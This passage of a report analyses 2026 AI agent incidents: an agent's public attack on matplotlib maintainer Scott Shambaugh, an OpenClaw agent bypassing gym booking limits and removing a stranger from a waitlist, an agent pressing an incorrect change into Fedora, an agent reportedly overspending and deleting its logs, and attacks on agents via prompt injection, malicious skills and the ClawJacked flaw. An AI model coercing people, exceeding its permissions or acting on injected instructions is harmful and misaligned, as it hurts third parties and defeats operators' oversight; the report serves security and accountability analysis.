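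The agent's use of the keys was partly defensible, since they belonged to the project and ordinary programs routinely read such files. But a contractor who found a client's credit card in the office would ask before using it, even if nobody had forbidden it. dev112 expected Codex to ask because Claude Code always had, and accepts part of the blame for assuming the two products behaved alike.

### An agent with its own wallet

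On 20 February 2026, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave his agent Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL, an X account, and the task of turning the money into $1 million. ForkLog reports that strangers then created a joke currency called LOBSTAR and assigned its fees to the agent's wallet. The agent ended up with about 5% of all LOBSTAR.

An X user asked the agent Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, a few hundred dollars, to treat an uncle's tetanus, which the user blamed on a lobster. The agent sent its entire holding of LOBSTAR. ForkLog puts the value at about $250,000, while Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) gives $441,788. Both are paper values, because selling so much of a small currency at once would push down its price. The public transaction record shows that the recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000.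 Since the tokens had been a gift, Pash's original $50,000 wasn't part of the loss.

Whale Alert cites observers who suspected a misplaced decimal point or an interface problem. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) instead attributes the transfer to a session crash that erased the agent's knowledge of its existing balance, so it mistook everything in the wallet for a recent purchase. The crash is the better explanation if the agent really did send everything, because a decimal error would have matched the full balance only by coincidence.

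The agent made a single oversized payment through a route the operator had offered. The error resembles the file deletions in which a correct command ran on the wrong folder. Checking the wallet's balance before the transfer would probably have prevented it.

### Telling the three kinds apart

An investigator can usually distinguish the three kinds of overspending by comparing the charges with what the operator had allowed.

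| Kind of overspending | What the records show | What the operator had allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Endless repetition | Many similar calls and no new results | The individual steps, but not thousands of them |
| Oversized plan | Resources or payments out of proportion to the task | Use of the account, but not on this scale |
| Payment route never offered | Charges to a key or account meant for something else | No spending through that route |

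One incident can involve more than one kind, as when the DN42 agent had an oversized plan and then repeated it. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, describes a Codex agent that was supposed to check a user interface in July 2026. It reportedly started 826 further tasks, switched to a more powerful model and moved on to server infrastructure and release work. That would be an extremely oversized plan, but the case is unconfirmed. Cross identifies neither the user nor the original post, and says the agent deleted most of its logs.

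The $78,000 is also an estimate. Local counters for one group of 104 tasks totalled 147.9 billion tokens, and the cost of that many tokens depends heavily on how the agent used them. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, published a real bill that can be used for comparison. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*, his team of three deliberately used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, for $1,305,088.81. At that average of $2.16 per million tokens, the 104 tasks would cost about $320,000. But according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, Steinberger's bill would have been about $300,000 without the more expensive "Fast Mode". At that rate, the 104 tasks would cost about $74,000.

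Even a genuine bill may result from stolen keys or a provider's miscount rather than an agent's overspending. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that was charged $14,000 in one day after attackers stole its AWS keys and used them to run Claude. In another forum thread, also titled *Gpt-5.6*, a user who had logged 1,054 calls to that model calculated that OpenAI was counting and billing about nine times as many output tokens as the model had generated. Before blaming the agent for an unexpected bill, an operator can compare the provider's token count with the text in their own logs.

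## How agents harmed people who had no part in running them

Unlike operators who lose files or money, third parties did not choose to run an agent, and they usually can't read its instructions or switch it off. In 2026, one agent attacked a programmer's reputation, another removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, and a third spent weeks interfering with the bug reports of a Linux project. As with the DN42 scan, the people affected had to work out from the outside what the agent was doing and who was running it.

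### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Maintainers review code that strangers propose and decide whether to accept it. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh as saying that matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month and has received a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. Matplotlib therefore requires a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it.

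In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which signed its work MJ Rathbun, proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. According to Willison (2026), the proposal responded to a task labelled "Good first issue", which projects use to mark simple jobs for newcomers. Shambaugh closed the proposal, explaining that the task was meant for human contributors.

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh by name, and linked to it under the closed proposal. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), describes how the agent prepared the attack. It looked up Shambaugh's earlier contributions and found at least seven accepted changes that also improved speed. It then accused him of hypocrisy for rejecting its 36% improvement when matplotlib had accepted his 25% one, and blamed the rejection on ego and insecurity. Under "What I Learned",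 it wrote that "Research is weaponizable", and it planned to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down".

The accusation misses the point of the rule. Matplotlib wanted a person who understood the code, and a larger speedup doesn't supply one.

Shambaugh saw the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code, a form of coercion that AI companies test for. The agent later published an apology. Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* reports that the agent also deleted the original post, but Shambaugh writes that the post stayed up after the apology.

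The attack had some effect. About a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story, but its article contained quotes Shambaugh had never said or written, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. A later profile by the Casualty Actuarial Society, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, describes his loss of privacy as "tremendous".

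Shambaugh was also better placed to cope than most people. He says in his series of posts, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that he already knew how OpenClaw worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers' sites, and could spend hours that same day writing a reply. He thinks the reply worked, at least for now. Someone who found such a post months later, after an employer had read it, would have a much harder time.

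### Whether anyone ordered the post

With help from a reader, Robert Lehmann, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from its public GitHub records. The agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

The agent's activity at regular intervals over 59 hours is good evidence that software did the work, since nobody types that regularly for that long. It is much weaker evidence about who decided to attack Shambaugh. OpenClaw's scheduler would have kept the agent busy through the night even if the operator had sent it a message like "write a post about this guy" in the seventh hour. The speed of the research and writing is also weak evidence about who made the decision, because the operator could have given the order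 in a few seconds.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. In a statement that The Shamblog reproduces, they called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything it did. They had told it to find and fix bugs, schedule its own work and blog frequently, so that they could follow its progress without getting messages from it. Their own messages were short. When the agent reported a comment on its work, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

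The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One line of the denial reads, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the lines before and after it are both denials, so the operator almost certainly left out a "not".

The operator says that when the agent reported the negative feedback, they replied only "you should act more professional". But a comment from the agent's account mentions other guidance, including not to waste tokens arguing with maintainers. The agent may have embellished, or the operator may have sent more instructions than they admitted.

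"Autonomous" covers several decisions here, and the evidence for each is different.

| Decision | Who seems to have made it | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| To propose code to scientific projects | The operator, who gave the agent this job | Good: the operator admits it |
| To answer comments without asking | The operator, who told the agent to | Good: the operator admits it |
| To research and attack Shambaugh | Probably the agent | Limited: the operator's denial and indirect signs |
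| To publish without review | The operator allowed it and the agent did it | Fairly good: this fits the setup and the short messages |
| To keep the agent running for six more days | The operator | Good: the agent stayed active, and the operator knew about the complaints |

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that an operator ordered the attack or expected and approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

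He also cites writing style as evidence that the agent acted autonomously. The agent's posts have the dashes, bold text and headings typical of AI writing, whereas the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and rambles. The statement also has curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight ones, which suggests that the operator wrote the statement in a word processor and pasted it in. These differences help to show that a model wrote the attack but, like the timing, they can't show what the model had been told.

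The apology and the absence of further attacks seem more useful as evidence, because someone running the agent to provoke people would probably have continued. Shambaugh lists the operator's anonymity, half-hearted apology and six-day delay as evidence on the other side. A cryptocurrency named after the agent also appeared within an hour or two of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News. That could have given the operator a motive to stage the attack, but Shambaugh thinks it is more likely that opportunists created the cryptocurrency.

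Several commentators thought a person was more involved. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* describes the agent as "likely prompted by its operator". Pixel Envy expected a mixture of generated text and human intervention, and called it irresponsible to take the story at face value. Daniel Feenberg, commenting on Schneier's (2026) *Malicious AI*, objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. A reader of Shambaugh's blog found the attack too different in tone from the agent's other posts, and suspected an operator who was role-playing through the agent and took the rejection personally.

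Feenberg's objection is hard to answer because the best evidence is probably gone. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. Unless the operator kept a copy, deleting them erased the transcript, the schedule and the earlier versions of the instruction files. The model providers may have kept records of the agent's calls, but an investigator would first have to learn which provider's model wrote the post.

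Shambaugh's order of likelihood is reasonable, but his 75% is a personal estimate that relies partly on the account of the operator, who looks better if the agent acted alone. This case has the strongest evidence of any in the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study, yet nobody can show who chose the target.

### What SOUL.md can explain

The operator also published SOUL.md, the agent's persona file. It is written in plain English and contains no instructions to harm anyone. Shambaugh found no sign of a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model ignore its safeguards.

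Some of its lines are consistent with the attack. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, champion free speech, and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It also includes the line "Don't stand down. If you're right, you're right!" A model with these lines in its context could easily treat a routine rejection as bullying and a public attack as the expected response.

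Other lines in the file point the opposite way, including "Charm over cruelty" and, under "The Only Real Rule", an instruction not to be an asshole or leak private information. But the rule continues, "Everything else is fair game". The attack drew on Shambaugh's public record, so it didn't break the rule against leaking private information. Whether it broke the rule against being an asshole was left to the model's judgement.

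The file therefore makes the attack less surprising, but it doesn't establish the cause. The agent's context would also have included the rejection, the operator's messages and whatever the agent had saved from earlier work. To measure the effect of "Don't stand down", someone would have to put the same model through many similar rejections with and without the line. The operator hasn't identified the model that wrote the post, and other agents may have run for months with similar instructions without attacking anyone.

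It is also unclear who wrote the lines. The file ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve", and Shambaugh notes that OpenClaw's default version also invites the agent to edit it. His main scenario therefore has two versions, one in which the operator wrote a combative file and paid little attention to the result, and one in which the agent gradually made its own file more combative. The operator says they don't know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech appeared. The agent had spent time on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, and may have picked up some of its tone there.

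The spelling suggests that the operator wrote at least one of those lines. The free speech line refers to the "1st ammendment", and the opening reads "Your a scientific programming God!" Language models rarely make such mistakes. The agent could have copied a misspelled line, but it seems more likely that the operator wrote it and forgot. "Don't stand down" has no misspelling to suggest who wrote it.

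SOUL.md included an instruction to tell the operator about any change to the file. If the agent edited it, either the agent didn't tell the operator or the operator didn't notice or remember the message. A dated backup would have shown when each line was added, and Shambaugh had asked for the file's history before the operator came forward.

The published text may not be genuine. The agent had posted nearly the same file on its blog, without the last several lines, but this is weak confirmation because the operator could also post there. If the file is real, an operator can't assume that an agent is safe around strangers just because its instructions contain nothing malicious.

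### A stranger's place on a gym waiting list

An Australian man whom the press calls Andrew asked OpenClaw, which he used as a personal assistant, to book his morning gym classes. ABC News published his story on 10 August 2026. According to Information Age's retelling, *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent got past the gym's booking restrictions and secured classes months in advance. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent removed the customer in first place and told Andrew that he had gone from fourth to third.

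Andrew asked the agent to put the customer back, and it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back". The gym's staff could presumably have done so if he had called them. Information Age reports that he had the agent email the software company about the security flaw it had used, which protects other customers but doesn't give this one their place back.

Reports differ on what the customer lost. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* says the agent kicked a participant out of the class. The agent's own message refers to "waitlist position #1", and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, also says the customer was removed from a waiting list. Losing a place on the list is a smaller loss than losing a place in the class, though the customer may have missed the class either way.

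The evidence comes mainly from Andrew and his chat with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and the most popular comment in a Reddit discussion advised taking his claims with "a huge grain of salt". Willison (2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) reports that researchers who recreated the situation saw the same model cancel another member's booking in two runs. This makes Andrew's account more credible but does not confirm it.

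The Australian Signals Directorate calls this specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal through a shortcut that conflicts with the user's intent. The label fits the early bookings well, but the waiting list is less clear. Andrew could only move up the list if a stranger ahead of him gave up or lost their place. He may have imagined that the agent would watch for cancellations or write to the gym, and a person in the agent's place would probably have understood that. Still, the agent had just shown him that it would bypass the gym's limits, so he had good reason to ask how it planned to move him up.

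The agent told Andrew that it had "tested" the removal on the person in first place. The test itself caused the harm, as it did when Claude tried out a delete script on Sebastien Guillemot's real home folder. The agent could have reported that the removal seemed possible and let Andrew decide.

Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that the incident, in which a customer lost their place, was "pretty fun". He said it could have happened with any framework and that the latest models from the top companies usually refuse to do such things. He is probably right about the framework, since the agent needed little more than access to the booking system.

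### Bugs and patches in Fedora

An agent's work on Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, is better documented, although nobody knows who ran the agent. On 27 May 2026 Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for Fedora, wrote to the project's mailing lists about the account of a contributor named Nathan Giovannini. An AI agent appeared to be using the account to handle bug reports.

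The agent had assigned dozens of bugs to the account, although Giovannini couldn't fix them in Fedora because he didn't maintain the affected software. It had closed some bugs as soon as it proposed a fix to another project, before the fix had reached Fedora's users. It had dismissed others as not bugs, sometimes with comments that mostly repeated the original report. In one case it confidently blamed the firmware and recommended installing a driver, which Williamson considered difficult and potentially problematic.

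It also submitted an incorrect change to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying with generated justifications until the maintainer gave in. The Context's *Three agent mishaps, one root cause* reports that the change was released in Anaconda 45.5 before the developers reversed it. Tutorial of Life's *An AI agent submitted code to Fedora* (2026) dates the release to 26 May and the reversal, in version 45.6, to a week later, on 2 June.

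The agent had used the account regularly for about two weeks before Williamson noticed. Martin Kolman, who works on Anaconda, wrote that the team had spent a lot of time reviewing proposals from what looked like an eager new contributor. The replies were a bit odd but always plausible. Williamson then had to go through every bug report the account had touched. No one has reported lasting damage, but the agent took up the time of people who had never agreed to supervise it.

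Giovannini replied that someone had stolen his login details and that he wasn't behind the agent. Williamson wasn't sure, because the new GitHub account that Giovannini presented as his own was an hour old and the latest emails didn't read like Giovannini's earlier ones. Williamson wrote that he didn't know which of three possibilities was true: the theft was real and Giovannini was back in control, there had been no theft and Giovannini had run the agent all along, or an attacker was still answering Giovannini's email.

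Some reports make firmer claims than Williamson did. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* describes the account as "hijacked", and Bansal's *Rogue AI Agent Infiltrates Fedora Project, Merges Malicious Code via Compromised Credentials* calls the code malicious. Williamson stressed that nothing he had found so far looked "outright *malicious*". Kolman still thought the pattern was worrying, and pointed out that the early stages of the xz attack could have looked much like this. In that attack, which came to light in 2024, someone spent years earning the trust of a small software project and then added a hidden way to break into computers.

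### Finding the operator

A victim who wants compensation needs to know whom to ask. Matplotlib's maintainers could see everything the Rathbun agent did on GitHub, but not who had set it up. Fedora had a contributor's real name but couldn't tell whether he was the operator. The operator came forward only in the gym case, through the press and under a first name. The customer who lost their place there may never have learned why.

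Some private companies have better information about who runs an agent. GitHub has an account's login records, a server company knows who pays for the server, and a model provider knows whose API key was used for each call. In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order such companies to identify them. This costs money and takes months, and it can fail if the operator used false details or the companies have deleted their records.

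Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law must first solve the problem of identifying which AI is responsible. Agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and what seems to be one agent is often several instances based on different models. The Rathbun agent fits this description because its operator kept changing the model. But the person who set it up stayed the same throughout, and for Shambaugh that person mattered much more than the model.

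Volunteers may also try to unmask an operator. Shambaugh found clues to the location and background of Rathbun's operator but didn't publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt. A commenter on Hacker News mentions "amateur journalism" that may have identified the operator. A wrong guess would harm another innocent person, so it is better to save the posts, account names and times and give them to the platform or a lawyer.

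### What platforms and courts can do

Asking the platform to act is the quickest remedy. According to LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, Fedora revoked the group privileges of the account involved, and The Context adds that only this stopped the account from reassigning and closing bugs. A platform can also remove a defamatory post, but it can't make the operator pay damages. In the United States, federal law generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users publish.

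Removing an account can also remove evidence. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, but he asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. A victim who wants a post taken down should first save a copy, with its web address and the time.

Under defamation law, a victim can sue the person responsible for a false and damaging statement. In most American cases, someone who isn't a public figure has to show that the statement was presented as fact, it was false, other people saw it, and the publisher was at least negligent. Calling Shambaugh insecure is probably an opinion, which the law protects. He also says the post included "obvious factual hallucinations", and those are a better basis for a claim if they damaged his reputation.

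The interesting question in such a case would be whether the operator was negligent. The operator told the agent to blog frequently and answer comments without asking, and apparently had no way of checking a post before it went out. Leaving the attack online after hearing the complaints looks worse. Shambaugh argues that the agent's exact degree of autonomy doesn't change what the incident means for everyone else. But it could matter a great deal in court, because an operator who ordered the attack acted deliberately, while one who didn't may only have been careless.

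Computer-misuse laws fit these cases less well because they are mostly written for people who knowingly enter or alter a system without permission. Andrew could say he had only asked for a better place on the list and hadn't known what the agent would do. That defence is weaker for the second request than for the first, and it would probably fail if he asked for the same thing again. In the Fedora case, whoever used Giovannini's account without permission could face charges, but if Giovannini ran the agent himself, he mainly broke the project's rules.

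Even a successful prosecution doesn't give the gym customer their place back. The main American statute also lets victims sue, but usually only if their losses reach $5,000, far more than a missed gym class costs.

TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes a simpler rule from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is bound by contracts that its human agent signs in its name, and he sees no reason to excuse the company when the agent is software. Under this rule, Rathbun's operator couldn't avoid responsibility by saying that the post was the agent's idea.

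A comment from the Rathbun agent's account disagreed, arguing that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. But an operator can switch the agent off at any time, as Rathbun's eventually did. It is harder to say how far an operator's responsibility extends under Schneier's rule if a stranger steals the agent's login or tricks it into misbehaving.

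Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, compares ordinary liability with immunity for companies that take precautions in advance and with no-fault compensation, which pays victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. Of the three, only no-fault compensation would help someone harmed by an agent whose operator can't be found, but somebody has to fund it. It also works better for losses that have a price, such as a missed class, than for damage to a reputation.

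### Identification and anonymity

Shambaugh wants laws that require AI agents to identify themselves, hold operators liable, make agents traceable to their owners and oblige platforms to enforce these rules. He contrasts the agent with Ars Technica, which admitted its mistake after publishing the invented quotes. The reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew whom to criticise, and both the reporter and the site had reputations to protect. The agent had no reputation to protect, and its operator was hidden.

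AI Frontiers makes a similar case for agent IDs, which would link an agent's actions to registered records, because people harmed by untraceable agents currently have no recourse. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) reports that US Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill, S. 5051, would have the federal standards agency NIST find or develop ways to verify an agent's identity, registration and actions. The firm lists liability for an agent's unauthorised conduct among the open questions, so the bill could make it easier to find Rathbun's operator without settling the operator's liability.

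Part of the technology already exists. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* describes Web Bot Auth, a system for programs that visit websites. It relies on a pair of matching digital keys:

1. The program's operator keeps one key secret and publishes the other.
2. The program uses the secret key to sign each request it sends to a website.
3. The website checks the signature against the published key. If they match, the request came from someone who holds the secret key.

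Signed requests work well for a company that wants websites to recognise its programs. For an agent like Rathbun, a signature would show only that the same keyholder had sent several requests, unless a register connected the key to a person. Someone could also steal the key and use it. If someone did take over Giovannini's account, a stricter identity system might have made people even more confident in blaming the wrong man.

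Enforcement is the hardest part because OpenClaw is open-source software, so an operator can remove any code that adds a signature. An agent without a signature looks like a person with an ordinary account, as Rathbun did on GitHub. To keep out unsigned agents, a platform would have to make its human users prove that they are human, or even who they are. The misconduct of other people's agents would then make it harder to stay anonymous for people who need to, such as whistleblowers or anyone hiding from a stalker.

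Rathbun's operator had a more personal reason to stay anonymous. On Hacker News, one commenter thought the anonymity showed that the operator wanted to escape all accountability. Another sympathised and wrote, "A hundred thousand angry strangers with pitchforks isn't the accountability we're looking for." Both have a point, because the operator owed an answer to Shambaugh but not to the whole internet.

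There is also a case for not requiring agents to register. Goodman suggests that independent agents could help people find the best deals and avoid websites' manipulative designs. Platforms that could insist on approved agents might block those that serve users at the platforms' expense, and certification would be harder for hobbyists than for large companies. An ID rule would also have the same gap as the AI companies' safeguards, which Shambaugh himself points out don't cover open models running on people's own computers.

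A reasonable compromise would be to give each agent a public number, like a car's number plate. A registrar would keep the operator's name private, but a court could order its release if someone showed that the agent had probably harmed them. Shambaugh could then have found out whom to sue without exposing the operator to mass harassment. Operators who set out to harass people would leave the number off, so the scheme would work better on people like Andrew, who meant no harm. Even then, the gym customer could use the number only if the booking system recorded which agent had made the change and the gym told them.

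## How attackers took over people's agents

Sometimes an agent does harm because an outsider has taken control of it. According to Security Boulevard's *Latest OpenClaw Flaw Can Let Malicious Websites Hijack Local AI Agents* (2026), OpenClaw can reach sensitive data, reads content from untrusted sources and can act outside the user's system, for example by sending email. These abilities are dangerous in combination. An agent that reads strangers' emails can't leak its operator's passwords if it doesn't have them or can't send anything. But even answering an invitation requires reading a stranger's message, checking the operator's calendar and sending a reply, so a useful assistant usually needs all three.

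An attacker can reach an agent through the text it reads, the skills it loads or the control panel its operator uses. Researchers have found hundreds of malicious skills and at least one theft of an agent's files. Other reports describe weaknesses without naming a victim, and journalists often confuse these weaknesses with actual attacks.

### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

In *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare prompt injection to an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent the older attack by keeping commands separate from data, but a language model receives both in the same text.

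An operator might ask an agent to summarize a web page that contains a hidden instruction to upload a settings file. The model may treat the instruction as part of the job and use its normal tools to read and send the file, so each step can look legitimate by itself. Ying and colleagues also warn that an agent can save a planted instruction to its memory and follow it in a later, unrelated task.

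Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, quotes someone who set up a decoy OpenClaw server and received the first probes within minutes. Some contained prompt injections, but the more sophisticated attackers ignored the model and directly attacked the Gateway, the program that runs the agent. Controlled experiments are needed to measure how often such attempts work on real agents, because a decoy can't show this.

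### Malicious skills

The evidence on skills is much better. At the start of February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public directory, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then in the directory and found that 341 were malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

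Most of these skills posed as useful tools, such as a YouTube summarizer or a cryptocurrency tracker. Their instructions required the user to first install another program, which was an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, browser data and files and sends them to the attacker. This kind of attack only needs to fool the user. One skill disguised as a weather tool instead sent the file containing the agent's own keys to an outside server.

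By 16 February Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen from 12% to under 8%. VPNCentral gives a higher figure from the Chinese security company Antiy, which had linked 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts by 5 February. One account had published 677 of them. The two companies must have counted differently, perhaps because Antiy included packages that ClawHub had already removed.

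All these figures count skills, not victims, so a skill that nobody installed counts as much as one used to rob many people. Even a download doesn't prove that anyone followed the skill's instructions.

ClawHub responded by screening skills automatically. But Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the directory from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two delivered infostealers, and a third hid its malware in a file too large for many scanners to process.

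The other two skills contained no conventional malware. The harmful part of each was an instruction in plain language, which gives a virus scanner little to find. One, money-radar, gave financial advice but told the agent always to use links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time after installation. The second, letssendit, told agents to pool their cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet. The publisher would then buy a new joke currency at the lowest price before giving the agents any. Unit 42 doesn't report how many agents paid in or how much they lost. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

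Koi and Palo Alto Networks both sell protection against malicious skills, so they have an interest in reporting large numbers. But Koi published the names of all 341 skills in its first count, so others can check it.

### A confirmed theft

In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had taken the OpenClaw files of one identifiable victim. The malware had no special feature for OpenClaw and picked up the files in a general sweep for anything sensitive. It took:

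- the agent's settings, including the token that grants access to the Gateway
- the private key that identifies the victim's device
- SOUL.md, the agent's persona file, and its memory files

A thief could use the token to connect to the agent if its Gateway was reachable from outside, and the key to pose as the victim's device. Hudson Rock doesn't report that anyone did either, so the theft of the agent's files is confirmed but a takeover is not. It also doesn't explain how the malware got onto the computer, so there is no basis for blaming a skill. The victim can replace the token and the key, but any private details in the memory files remain exposed.

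### The ClawJacked flaw

On 26 February 2026, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) described a flaw that became known as ClawJacked. The Gateway trusted connections from its own computer. But a web page open in the operator's browser also runs on that computer, so a malicious page could connect too. The page could guess the password hundreds of times a second, because the limit on failed attempts didn't apply to local connections. If the page guessed correctly, the Gateway accepted it as a trusted device without asking the operator, and the attacker could give the agent orders.

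The risk depended on the password. At 500 guesses a second, trying 100,000 common passwords takes a little over three minutes, while trying every combination of ten lowercase letters and digits would take about 230,000 years. An operator who used a long random token was fairly safe.

Oasis Security demonstrated the whole attack but named no victims. OpenClaw's developers released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, wrote that the flaw "could have allowed" a takeover. OECD's *Critical OpenClaw AI Vulnerability Allows Malicious Websites to Hijack Local AI Agents* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident monitor, says attackers had exploited it "in the wild", but Oasis Security's report doesn't support that. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* treats ClawJacked, malicious skills and deleted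 emails as a single incident.

The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that there were none, because the Gateway didn't log failed local guesses. A successful attacker would probably have left other traces, such as an unfamiliar device on the list of trusted devices.

Ying and colleagues use the name ClawJacked for a different flaw, CVE-2026-25253, in which a malicious link made the victim's browser send the access token to an attacker. Checking whether an old installation was vulnerable therefore means looking up both flaws.

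### Control panels open to the internet

OpenClaw's control panel is normally reachable only from the computer it runs on. Many operators want to use it from anywhere, so they rent a server and open the panel to the internet. According to Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, these operators ran into OpenClaw's warnings and error messages and looked for settings to turn the protection off. The software required a password or token, but accepted the single letter "a" as one.

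Several companies scanned the internet for these panels. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives the earliest count in the table. SecurityScorecard's first count comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, and its later one comes from Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026).

| Who counted | When (2026) | How | Exposed installations |
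|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Searched for the title of the control panel's web page | 21,639 |
| Cruz, for Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Scanned OpenClaw's default port every day and added up the distinct installations | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine | By 9 February | Scanned the whole internet | 40,214, at 28,663 addresses |
| SecurityScorecard, in Constantinescu | By 12 February | Continued its scanning | More than 135,000 |

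Cruz's total includes installations that were online for only one day, while the Censys figure is for a single date. The column is therefore not a growth curve, although SecurityScorecard says that exposure increased as more people adopted OpenClaw. An unsigned article on longform.social gives a later Censys count of 63,070 for 31 March, less than half of SecurityScorecard's February figure. According to the article, the two companies use comparable methods but were measuring different things, so the lower count doesn't show that operators had closed half the panels.

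An exposed panel doesn't prove that an agent was hijacked. Censys found that most of the panels it could reach still required a token. Çelebi (2026) nevertheless described SecurityScorecard's 28,663 addresses as more than 28,000 systems that hackers had compromised. SecurityScorecard linked only 549 installations, 1.4% of its first count, to earlier breaches, and that link doesn't establish that anyone got in through OpenClaw.

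There is some direct evidence of attackers looking for agents. Between 10 March and 13 April 2026, a decoy server run by a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 requests, or one or two a day, for files belonging to OpenClaw and other AI tools. These were only attempts, since the decoy had nothing to steal.

### What users and developers reported

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) draws on security reports from OpenClaw's users and developers. The researchers began with more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, written between January and July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers kept the 162 that described a concrete security concern. Those posts had 1,787 comments. The researchers also kept 180 of the 358 issues with a security label on OpenClaw's GitHub page.

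They then matched each report to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found 521 weaknesses of 59 types.

| Category | Weaknesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access, such as weak logins or overly broad permissions | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of private data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% |
| Running unsafe code, including malicious skills | 61 | 11.7% |
| Poorly protected passwords and keys | 35 | 6.7% |
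| Network | 22 | 4.2% |
| Uncontrolled use of tokens and other resources | 18 | 3.5% |
| Missing logs, alerts or approvals | 18 | 3.5% |

Access problems are the most common, which is consistent with the scan results. In the injection category, the Reddit posts are mostly about prompt injection, but the GitHub issues more often concern ordinary programming errors in how the software checks its input.

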